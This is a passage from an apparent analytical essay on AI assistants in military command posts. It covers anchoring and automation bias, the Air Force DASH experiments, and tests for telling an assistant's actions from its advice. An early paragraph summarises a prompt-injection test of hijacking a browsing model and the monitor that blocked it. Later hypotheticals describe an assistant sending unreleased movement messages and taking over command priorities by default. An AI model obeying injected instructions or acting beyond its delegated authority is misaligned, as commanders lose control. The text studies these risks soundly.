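Staff can check a random sample of the direct messages afterwards, as they can with reports that trigger no alert. The allied manual already calls for daily or weekly examination of transmitted messages to check that releasing officers follow procedure. Reading a 5% sample takes about 50 minutes a day. If one direct message in a hundred is faulty, staff have a 91% chance of finding at least one faulty message within two weeks. That is enough to discover that a template is wrong, but the check comes too late to stop a message that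 turns a convoy around on the first day.

Software can also screen messages before they are sent. Anthropic's "auto mode" checks the material a model reads for hostile instructions, and a second program approves or blocks each action the model tries to take. In tests with 110 web-browsing scenarios, Anthropic tried to hijack Fable 5.1 ten times in each. The attack succeeded 29 times without safeguards and never with auto mode on. The result is encouraging, although Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model. The tests also measured deliberate attacks, whereas a headquarters will probably see more honest mistakes, such as a message that names the wrong ford. A screening program could catch that mistake only if it had a record of which ford the commander had chosen.

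Delay can also do harm, so navies accepted somewhat less checking long before AI. According to the 1964 manual, a contact report, which announces the first sight of an enemy force, took priority over every other kind of naval message. The ship could send the enemy's numbers, course and speed afterwards in amplifying reports. An assistant that detects tanks at the river might reasonably be allowed to do the same, sending a short warning at once and details later. A false warning could still send the antitank company to the wrong crossing before the correction arrives.

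## How AI drafts and options anchor the officer who approves them

An officer who reads every message before releasing it can still approve a bad one, because the draft influences the officer's judgment. The officer sees a finished plan before thinking the problem through, and usually has less time to check it than a staff would have needed to write it. Anchoring, automation bias and a fixed menu of options can each mislead the officer, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

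### Anchoring, automation bias and fixed menus

Anchoring is the tendency of later judgments to stay close to a first figure, plan or draft. Suppose an assistant's draft allows 4 hours for a brigade to cross a river. An officer who would have estimated 8 hours without the draft decides that 4 is too low and changes it to 6, which still leaves the schedule two hours short. This can happen whoever wrote the draft, and even if the officer distrusts it.

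Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In this version, the officer has the engineers' estimate of 8 hours but leaves the software's figure of 4 unchanged because the software is usually right. Psychologists call this an error of commission. An error of omission is a failure to act because the software gave no alert.

A fixed list of options can mislead even an officer who judges each one correctly, because the best choice (waiting a day, for instance) may not be on it. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that a system that controls the number and variety of choices can steer people, often without their noticing, toward choices they might not have made on their own.

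Putting a captain's name on the draft might remove the automation bias, but the figure of 4 would still lower the officer's estimate. Correcting that figure would fix the schedule, but the draft would still leave out the missing option.

Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman proposed a measure of anchoring in 1995. Researchers show one group a low figure and another group a high one, ask both for an estimate, and compare the medians:

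> Anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose officers who saw a draft with a figure of 4 hours give a median estimate of 6 hours, and officers who saw a draft with a figure of 12 hours give a median of 10. The index is then (10 − 6) ÷ (12 − 4), or 0.5. A value of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 0.49, so the officers in this example are fairly typical.

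The index measures how far a figure pulls people's estimates toward it, but not whether they were right to move. In many laboratory studies the anchor is arbitrary, so any movement toward it is a mistake. But a competent planner's draft contains information, and an officer who ignored it would often do worse. Whether an officer should defer to an AI draft therefore depends on how good the drafts are, and the best public data on their quality come from the US Air Force.

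### Ten options in eight seconds

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The second, DASH-2, was about choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Seven developer teams, six of them from industry, watched crews work without machine help and had two weeks to build tools for them. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality.

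Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI tools generated ten courses of action in "roughly eight seconds", while staffs using traditional methods generated three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned this into a 400-fold difference in speed:

- AI tools: 10 options ÷ 8 seconds = 1.25 options per second
- Staff: 3 options ÷ 960 seconds = 0.003125 options per second
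- 1.25 ÷ 0.003125 = 400

The machine's advantage was 400-fold because its options arrived 120 times sooner and there were more than three times as many. Getting options sooner helps a waiting commander, but getting more of them adds reading. At two minutes an option, reading ten takes 20 minutes and reading three takes 6. From the request to the end of the reading, the commander would need about 20 minutes with the machine and 22 with the staff, so nearly all of the advantage would disappear. To keep it, the commander would have to skim or let software choose which options to show.

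The tools produced so many options that some had to be filtered out before an officer could choose among them. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Any rule that cuts those 300 to ten determines which options the officer chooses from.

Claude also had doubts about the options, which "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. According to Henley's official account, the software's accuracy was on a par with human performance. Both accounts could be true if the crews also made plenty of mistakes. Henley also reports that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised validity from 70% to more than 90%. That is an encouraging sign that developers can fix such tools quickly, but it also means that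 one overlooked factor had made about a fifth of the recommendations invalid.

### The best system in DASH-3

DASH-3, in September 2025, required longer sequences of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's options were valid.

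John Ohlund, the Air Force colonel who ran the project, gave most of the reasons for treating this striking result with caution. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, he said the organizers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the company with the 97% system had first cleaned up all the data and spreadsheets. Generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

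The comparison also sets the best of several systems against the human participants as a whole. Comparing it with the best human crew would have been fairer. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 involved weather, which the DASH-3 simulation did not fully include, so organizers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% may therefore be weak evidence about the kind of mistake that worried Claude.

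Later experiments have added less on this point. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a follow-on experiment, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes workload data from a joint Air Force and Space Force crew. Evidence from outside this series is limited. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) notes that secrecy keeps public evaluations of complete planning systems scarce.

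### What validity rates mean for the person approving

Even when each option is very likely to be valid, a list of options can still include an invalid one. If each option is valid with probability *v* and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is invalid is 1 − *v*¹⁰. At 97% validity, that chance is about 26%. At 70%, it is about 97%, so a reviewer can expect an invalid option on nearly every list.

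Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, because one model tends to repeat the same mistakes across all ten options. If the software ignores fog, every option that relies on a camera fails in fog. The table compares independent errors with the opposite extreme, in which the ten options are all valid or all invalid.

| Validity | At least one invalid, independent errors | At least one invalid, shared errors | All ten invalid, independent errors | All ten invalid, shared errors |
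|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 26% | 3% | practically never | 3% |
| 70% | 97% | 30% | 6 in a million | 30% |

When the options in a list share an error, the list looks more consistent but is more dangerous than if the errors were independent. A reviewer who notices that one plan uses radar and another a camera may ask why, but a shared error creates no such difference to notice. A commander who rejects the first option is also no safer with the second, because it contains the same error.

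What finally matters is how many faulty plans get through. If a reviewer detects a share *d* of the faulty ones, the share of all plans that are faulty and approved anyway is

> (1 − *v*) × (1 − *d*)

An officer who defers completely to the machine has a detection rate of zero. In the comparison with alternatives below, the 97%, 70% and 48% come from the DASH experiments, but the 90% for a staff on familiar ground and all the detection rates are invented.

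| Plan and review | Validity | Faults detected | Faulty plans approved per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best DASH-3 system, no checking | 97% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Best DASH-3 system, careful checking | 97% | 80% | 0.6 |
| DASH-2 tool before its fix, no checking | 70% | 0% | 30.0 |
| DASH-3 staff, careful checking | 48% | 80% | 10.4 |
| Staff on a familiar problem, careful checking | 90% | 80% | 2.0 |

Deferring to a machine with validity *m* works better than reviewing human plans with validity *h* whenever *d*, the share of faults the reviewer catches, is below 1 − (1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *h*). On the DASH-3 figures, the reviewer of human plans would have to catch more than 94% of the faults to do better than an officer who approves everything the best system produces. Reviewing human plans would also be slow, because a reviewer who caught 80% of the faults would send back about 42 plans in every 100.

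For staffs that get 90% of their plans right, the threshold falls to 70%, which good reviewers might reach. Against the 70% tool, those staffs would do better without review. So "never defer to the machine" and "the machine is more accurate" are both poor general rules. A staff needs to know the validity rates for its own kind of problem, but few staffs will know them.

The formula does not account for differences in how serious faults are or how easy they are to find. A wrong target matters more than a wrong call sign, and machine faults may be harder to spot than staff faults. If 90% of drafts from both staff and software are valid, but a reviewer catches 80% of the staff's faults and only 20% of the software's, the reviewer will miss 2 faulty drafts per 100 from staff and 8 per 100 from software.

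Officers may also catch a smaller share of faulty drafts as the software improves. Lyell and Coiera found in a 2016 review that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If better software raised the share of valid drafts from 90% to 97%, but reviewers relaxed and caught only 20% of the faulty ones instead of 80%, faulty approvals would rise from 2.0 to 2.4 per 100 drafts. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that uncritical deference also increases under the stress typical of war, and warns that a human at the end of the process may provide only an appearance of control.

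### How officers and student officers used AI plans

On July 18, 2025, a team on a course for theater army staff at the US Army War College played a wargame set in the Pacific. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the team asked Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network, for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The players noticed the flaw about thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

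The episode shows both anchoring and automation bias. The team built on the first plan it saw, which it might also have done with a colonel's plan, and one player then defended the plan because it came from a machine. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and no comparison team received the same flawed plan from a person.

In their other case, on July 1, officers training as Army strategists wrote US policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they had not just stuck to it. But neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan, which the facilitator considered an important omission. The omission was hard to notice because nothing on the screen mentioned Taiwan, just as the commander's brief didn't mention the ramp. The students might have forgotten Taiwan even without AI, since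 the scenario didn't mention it either.

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, it was often hard to get officers to use an AI model at all. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises in 2024 and 2025 in which a small number of students had access to one. Usage data and surveys showed that students used it most during mission analysis, early in planning, and less later on. They often preferred to ask each other. An Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when planning supplies or information operations than when working on artillery.

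That habit makes sense for learning, since a novice gains more from general knowledge than an expert does. It is more worrying when officers review the model's work, because they relied on it most where they were least able to catch its mistakes. In a headquarters short of specialists, an officer who needed AI to draft a supply annex may well have to check it too.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

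*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most informative controlled experiment, which tested 236 future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. They first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

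In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These rates seem to understate the problem by including trials in which the advice was right. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 easier trials that should have included any AI advice. In the paper's statistical model, the rates for trials with wrong advice are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

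Both groups rejected correct advice in about 44% to 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That may be true of some staffs, but this figure may not show it. If the advice was right about half the time, 44% of all trials would be nearly nine in ten of the trials with correct advice. The figure therefore probably includes many people who kept their first answer because the advice agreed with it.

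The adviser's described level of testing influenced cadets more than whether it was an AI or a human. They changed their answers about as often for an AI adviser (6.5%) as for a human one (6.1%), but nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5%) as when it was supposedly still in testing (4.6%). Relying on such a description is sensible if it is accurate, but it also means that an officer's trust may depend on how the software is described in its welcome screen.

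The cadets' military training may explain their better results, but other differences could too. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after an adjustment for practice scores, however. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. More importantly for command posts, identifying a wing shape in ten seconds is very different from reading a plan with no answer key, and the experiment could not measure errors of omission.

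The civilian data came from an earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make a staff more trusting of AI before further training made it more careful. None of the participants was recruited for being an officer, and a well-trained human analyst swayed them more than any AI did.

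Accidents have followed both from relying on automated systems and from overriding them. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the automated systems of Patriot air-defense missiles, along with a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite a 1988 case in which, by their account, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* overrode correct output from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

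### When the officer anchors the assistant

An officer who doubts a figure may ask the assistant to check it, but language models anchor too. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports that an open model, gpt-oss-120B, had an anchoring index of 0 on facts it knew and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities it could not know. People usually fall in between because they tend to know a little and adjust only partway from the anchor.

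The time a brigade will need at a particular ford on a particular night is closer to an invented quantity than to a known fact. If one officer asks the assistant to check an estimate of 4 hours and another asks it to check an estimate of 12, an anchoring index of 0.95 implies that its answers will be about 7.6 hours apart. Each officer would receive what looked like independent confirmation. The assistant might then put the figure in a draft, where it would anchor the next reader.

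This was one model, and not among the strongest. An assistant that can look up the engineers' report would presumably do better. Results can also depend on how the test is set up. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different prompts, anchors and questions to make 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, to show that researchers' choices can lead to different conclusions. Still, *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that an anchor measurably shifts the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, so the effect isn't only polite phrasing. The easiest precaution is to ask the model without giving one's own estimate.

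### Forming a view before opening the draft

Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before consulting AI. Everyone in the aircraft experiment answered before seeing the advice, and the low switching rates are consistent with this remedy working. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped. A first answer can also become an anchor. An officer who has committed to the northern route may defend it against a better draft.

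An officer can wait before consulting AI and still not form a view. The War College instructors had discouraged their team from using AI at the outset, and the team adopted the flawed plan anyway. The approving officer would probably do better to spend two minutes, before opening the draft, writing down the hours needed, the main risk and the preferred route. Any difference between these notes and the draft would then give the officer something specific to ask about. Chapa and Cantu similarly propose that planners compare their own analysis with AI recommendations at every stage, which works only if they have done one.

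### Withholding the ranking

A staff can also show the options in random order, without scores or a "recommended" label, and reveal the machine's ranking after the officer has chosen. No one has directly tested this in a command post, but the cadets' response to the testing label suggests that such cues matter, and a ranking is a stronger cue than a description.

A single score can also hide what a commander cares about. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested COA-GPT, an early planning assistant from the US Army Research Laboratory, in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. They gave GPT-4 models a mission, a terrain description and some doctrine, and had them plan an attack across a river. They generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. The best version scored only 3.4% below a human expert, but COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units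 than the other methods did. The scoring rule gave 10 points for destroying an enemy unit and took away 10 for losing a friendly one, so a plan with heavier losses could score nearly as well.

The setup probably explains part of the difference, because the human could redirect units throughout the battle while COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start. Even so, a commander who saw only the scores would have missed the losses. A display that lists expected casualties, time and fuel separately avoids this but takes longer to read. Withholding a good ranking also has a drawback, since an officer given 300 unranked options may take the first that looks acceptable.

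### Requiring options that really differ

COA-GPT's instructions required each course of action to "differ significantly from the others", which Army planners also expect of a human staff. The prompt couldn't guarantee this, and the system could only order units to advance to a point while fighting anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. Ten plans made of those two commands could differ in which bridge each tank used, but a plan to wait a day would have been hard to express.

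The feedback in the experiment was also narrow. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two scripted corrections for every plan, one of which was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The plans improved, which shows that the model could follow good corrections, but the experiment didn't test whether a commander who had just read the plan would have thought of them.

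Asking the same model for more answers is unlikely to be enough. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reaches that conclusion for numerical estimates and several other kinds of judgment, and there is reason to expect the same of plans because the model's answers share blind spots. A better rule would require options to differ in at least two named respects, such as the route, the timing, the main effort or the risk the commander accepts, which software can check. The staff could also reserve one place on every list for "wait" and another for a plan made without the assistant. Making that plan would take the longest, about 19 minutes at the pace of DASH-3, but it is the only one of these measures that could have put Taiwan on the list.

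### Human staffs anchor commanders too

Experienced officers may reply that none of this is new. Commanders have always chosen from a short list that somebody else wrote, and a chief of staff who favors one plan can easily present it next to two weak ones. The experiments support this reply, since human and AI advisers swayed the cadets about equally, and civilians followed a well-trained human most of all. A commander who will be anchored either way should prefer a plan from a 97% source to one from a 48% source.

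The reply is a good answer to the claim that AI drafts deserve special distrust, but a weaker reason to keep reviewing them in the old way, because an assistant can remove people who would otherwise have read a plan before it was approved, as it does with messages. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" and a solid starting point to build from. Building on a draft is reasonable when there is time to find the other 20%. But when the assistant drafts a plan in eight seconds and the commander is in a hurry, the approving officer may be the first person to read it.

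Human staffs also make different mistakes. Ten brigade staffs will misjudge a river crossing in different ways, and their division may notice the disagreement. If all ten use the same assistant, they may all wrongly allow 4 hours for the crossing, and the division's own assistant may produce the same estimate.

A commander can also ask a captain which options the staff rejected. A captain who spent the afternoon on the plan can usually remember, and may admit that nobody liked the southern route because the last exercise there went badly. An assistant's list of rejected options, like its other explanations, may not match what it considered unless the software recorded the options at the time.

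## Tests for telling action from advice

People who argue over whether an assistant acts or advises often mean different things by "acting". Engineers, courts, armies and philosophers have each distinguished action from advice for their own purposes. Seven of their tests are relevant to command posts, and these tests give conflicting results for much of what an assistant produces.

### Changes outside the conversation

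A natural test for a software engineer is whether the assistant changes anything outside the conversation. An assistant acts if it edits the shared map, but not if it only suggests the edit in writing. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an article from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, draws the same contrast using a holiday, where a generative tool suggests the best time to visit Italy and an agentic one books the flights and hotel.

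One test counts a tool call as an action if it writes to another system rather than only reading from it. Software can apply this test before the tool runs, because developers know which tools do this. But the test is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Saving a draft in a shared folder counts as an action, while a summary that leaves out a ramp in a riverbank does not, though the omission may send an antitank company to the wrong crossing. A read-only query can also do harm if it makes a warship transmit its radar picture, which can help an enemy locate the ship.

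Another test asks whether people can undo the change, and at what cost. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on military and intelligence AI, has a related requirement called controllability, the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A mistake does little harm if

> time to notice + time to correct < time until someone relies on it

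Suppose that at 0100 an assistant marks the wrong bridge as closed, and a convoy will reach the turnoff at 0120. If an officer notices at 0110 and takes two minutes to fix the entry, the convoy stays on its route. If the officer notices at 0140, the fix still takes two minutes, but by then the trucks have driven 22 minutes in the wrong direction and need another 22 to come back.

How hard something is to undo is a poor test of whether it is an action, though it is a good guide to how much it matters. A drone flight is an action even if the drone turns back after five minutes, while a commander may be unable to reverse a decision based only on advice.

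### A person who decides first

Officials usually ask instead whether a person decides before anything happens. This test is too easy to pass on its own, because an officer who presses "Release all" on 40 items counts as having decided on each one. A stricter version requires the person to have time, information and authority. Richard and colleagues found a similar assumption behind established methods of testing military systems, namely that an operator has the "awareness, authority, and time to intervene".

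A headquarters can have the necessary knowledge, authority and time without any one person having all three. For example, the intelligence sergeant may know that a report is four days old, while the operations officer has the authority to stop the mission and the night clerk has the time to ask questions. Unless they talk to each other before the effect occurs, nobody has made the decision that the test requires.

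It can also be unclear which decision counts. One hypothetical system in Richard and colleagues' paper coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as the situation changes. It may do so because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the output looks the same either way. The commander set the intent, but nobody decided that the second battalion should lose its artillery support at 0300, which is the decision that matters to that battalion. Richard and colleagues conclude that the right to set priorities has passed to the system by default.

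The test also depends on facts that software rarely records. A log can show that a major approved a draft at 0214, but not whether the major read it. There is also no standard for how long a review should take. Two minutes may be enough to check a grid reference but far too little to choose between two brigade plans.

### Reliance and the SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a company's claim that it only supplied information and left the decision to others. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and added that lenders make the decisions.

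The case, C-634/21, concerned an article of EU data protection law that restricts decisions made solely by automated processing when they significantly affect a person. The Court held that producing the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The effect on the applicant was serious because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

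The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation. The lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain because its score wouldn't count as a decision.

A command post could develop the same gap if a contractor ranks plans and points out that commanders decide, but the commander who picks the top plan cannot explain why it ranked first. This is only an analogy, since the EU law in question does not cover national security. The Court also did not define "strongly".

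A staff can measure officers' reliance on an assistant by showing the same two plans to 100 officers, with the northern plan ranked first for half of them and second for the others. If 40 of 50 choose the northern plan when it is ranked first and 15 of 50 when it is ranked second, the ranking alone has shifted the choice by 50 percentage points. This method is better than counting approvals, since officers may approve 95% of an assistant's recommendations because 95% of them are good.

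Heavy reliance is not always a fault, since gunners rightly rely almost completely on firing tables. Reliance also varies with the reader, so the same ranking could be a decision in one headquarters and advice in another, depending on how tired the staff are. This test is therefore useful for checking a headquarters that has used a tool for a month, but it is little help to a developer who must decide now whether the tool needs an approval step.

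### Authority and decision rights

Armies already classify what their members do by whether it requires permission. If a human would need delegated authority to do something, as an officer does to release a message, then an assistant that does it has acted. The main advantage of this test is that a staff can often look up the answer. The test also distinguishes drafting an order from sending it, even when the words are the same, since a captain may write "Attack at 0500" on a draft but may not send it to a battalion.

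However, armies wrote their rules for people working at human speed. No clerk needs special authority to forward one report to the right office. By the same reasoning, an assistant needs none to sort 2,000 reports a night, even though that sorting determines much of what the commander knows by morning. The test also identifies the authority an assistant should have, which may differ from what it can do. Richard and colleagues warn that a system exercises whatever authority its tools enable, whether or not a commander has granted it.

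The scheme in Alberts and Hayes's *Understanding Command and Control* (2006) supplies a broader test, under which an output is an action if it changes who decides, who communicates with whom or who knows what. This test can detect changes that no single message reveals. In one of Richard and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an ally connects its national system to a coalition network, bringing its own rules of engagement and chain of authorization. The engineers see this as an integration job, but it also changes which countries' staffs exchange information and through what channel, and no national authority has chosen the new arrangement.

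The test's breadth is also a weakness, because even a new telephone directory would meet it by changing who communicates with whom. The test is better suited to judging the decision to install an assistant than to judging the assistant's individual outputs.

### What the words do

A further test, from the philosophy of language, is whether saying the words is itself giving an order. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin distinguished between producing a meaningful sentence, doing something in saying it, such as warning, advising, promising or ordering, and having an effect on the listener, such as alarming or persuading them. "Clear Route Blue by 0300" is an order when the brigade commander says it and advice when a visiting engineer does, though the trucks may move in either case.

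Austin's account undercuts the defense that an assistant only produces words, because advising is itself an act that people perform with words. But it also supports a better defense, which is that advising and ordering are different acts whether or not the trucks move. John Searle added in *Speech Acts* (1969) that an order requires authority over the listener, and that advising someone is more like telling them what would be best for them than like asking them to do it. Austin noted that a promise spoken by an actor on stage is hollow, and a draft order is in much the same position until an officer signs it.

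Searle later described declarations, utterances that make something so, such as "The meeting is adjourned." An entry on the shared map works rather like one. Once the entry for bridge 14 reads "closed", every program that plans routes from the map treats the bridge as closed, whatever its actual condition.

Orders need a speaker with authority, and a language model has no rank, so the test, read strictly, implies that an assistant can never give an order, however many people obey it. The obvious fix is to ask how a reasonable lieutenant would take the message, since Austin thought that acts such as ordering and warning succeed only if the listener takes them as intended. Careful wording then gives little protection, because people often make requests indirectly ("Can you reach the salt?"). A lieutenant who reads "Recommend all vehicles clear Route Blue", posted under the headquarters' name,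 may well take it as an order. Even with this fix, the test doesn't cover wordless acts, such as pointing a radar at an aircraft.

### Seven tests on six outputs

The answers in the table depend on details, so they assume a specific example of each output. The summary is a half-page brief for the commander at 0600. The ranked list contains three plans. The draft order is waiting for an officer's signature. The sensor cue turns the mast camera toward the north road for ten minutes under an approved plan. The alert passes the patrol's report of the ramp to the antitank company. The chat message is the one about Route Blue, which no officer released.

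| Test | Situation summary | Ranked courses of action | Draft order awaiting signature | Sensor cue within a standing plan | Forwarded alert | Chat message to another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything outside the conversation change? | No | No | No | Yes, the camera turns | Yes, the company receives it | Yes, the unit receives it |
| Does a person with time, information and authority decide first? | Partly; nobody chose what to leave out | Yes, but only among three plans | Yes, if the signer has time to check | Yes, in advance | Not on sending; the captain decides how to respond | No |
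| How heavily does the recipient rely on it? | Heavily; few people reread the reports | Varies by staff | Varies with the time available | Completely; no person intervenes | Moderately; the captain can send a scout | Heavily, if it reads as an order |
| Would a human need delegated authority? | No | No | Only to sign it | Yes, and the plan grants it | Usually not | Yes, if it directs movement |
| What does undoing it cost? | Little, until someone plans around it | Little, until the commander chooses | Little, until someone signs | At most ten minutes of camera time | A correction, though the captain has read it | A lot, once trucks move |
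| Does it shift who decides, who talks to whom or who knows what? | Who knows what | Who decides | Who decides the details | Hardly | Who talks to whom and who knows what | All three |
| Does the utterance command? | No, it reports | No, it advises | Not yet | Only a machine | No, it warns | Quite possibly |

The tests give the most consistent results for the chat message, which counts as an action under nearly all of them. Their results differ most for the summary and the camera cue. If an action is a change outside the conversation, or something that needs delegated authority, then the camera cue is an action and the summary is not. Yet the camera cue is probably the most harmless item in the table, and the summary could lead the brigade to lose the battle.

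Much of the public argument seems to conflate whether an output is an action with whether anyone should worry about it. Officials can be right that a summary isn't an action even if critics are also right that it deserves more attention than many actions.

Small changes in detail can also change the answers. If the camera were working under the vaguer plan to "resolve gaps in the picture", no person would have decided in advance where to point it, and how fully the cue could be undone would depend on what the camera had been watching. The answers for the draft order depend just as much on how long its signer has to read it.

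### Two reassignments that look alike

Some of the hardest cases involve two outputs of the same kind. Richard and colleagues imagine an assistant that tracks units across a theater and proposes new tasks for them. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes reassigning the unit that screens the main effort, meaning the unit that watches for the enemy around the force with the most important task. The main effort commits to its attack one hour later, so the reassignment would leave it unscreened when it is most vulnerable.

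A tester would class both outputs as unit reassignments. Standard methods group inputs or outputs that should behave alike and sample from each group, so a tester might examine the maintenance unit and conclude that reassignments work. A complete list of units and data feeds wouldn't help, because the danger comes from the specific combination of unit, task and hour.

Several of the seven tests also fail to distinguish the two outputs, since both are similarly worded proposals. If the assistant had a tool for issuing reassignments, the two calls would differ only in the values it filled in.

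The authority test distinguishes the two orders better. A logistics officer can probably move a maintenance unit on routine authority, while removing the screen before an attack is a decision for the commander or the operations officer. The orders differ even more in how hard they are to undo. If the screening unit drives off at 0400 and the attack begins at 0500, the staff has to notice and recall it by 0430, because the drive back takes as long as the drive out. The maintenance unit could turn around at noon with little harm.

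But both tests work only for someone who knows that the attack starts at 0500 and that this unit is the screen. A permission attached to the "reassign unit" tool contains neither fact. Richard and colleagues conclude that a staff must define the limits of the assistant's authority before anyone can judge the quality of its decisions.

If the assistant in this example lists two moves, it is probably only proposing them, since any competent commander would refuse to strip the screen from an attack. But the commander might not notice that move in a list of forty, where each line gives a unit and two locations.

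### What Directive 3000.09 covers

When Americans argue about human control of military AI, they usually cite Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It is much narrower than many people who cite it suggest.

The directive applies to weapon systems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find possible targets, cue them to the operator and prioritize selected ones. People who authorize, direct or operate either kind must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Senior officials also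 review such weapons before development and again before fielding to check that they meet the policy (Wood and Hamilton, 2026, *Winning by the Rules*). A separate legal review assesses whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon at all.

Most of what a command assistant does lies outside these definitions. Summaries, warning orders and requests for trucks are not weapon systems. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so an assistant could redirect a surveillance drone without falling under the directive. Even an assistant that ranks targets does not make a weapon autonomous as long as an operator selects from the list. But if the assistant could send fire orders to guns without approval, the assistant and the guns together would arguably select and engage targets.

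Commentators read the directive differently. Annett and Giordano, two National Defense University researchers, write in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that it mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. That seems too broad. The directive's central requirement is for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to approve every engagement, let alone every use of AI.

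The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which could cover much more than weapons. On June 12 Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new version would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from decision-support software, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). But on September 23, after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described revision as a proposed remedy, and the 2023 text appears to still be in force.

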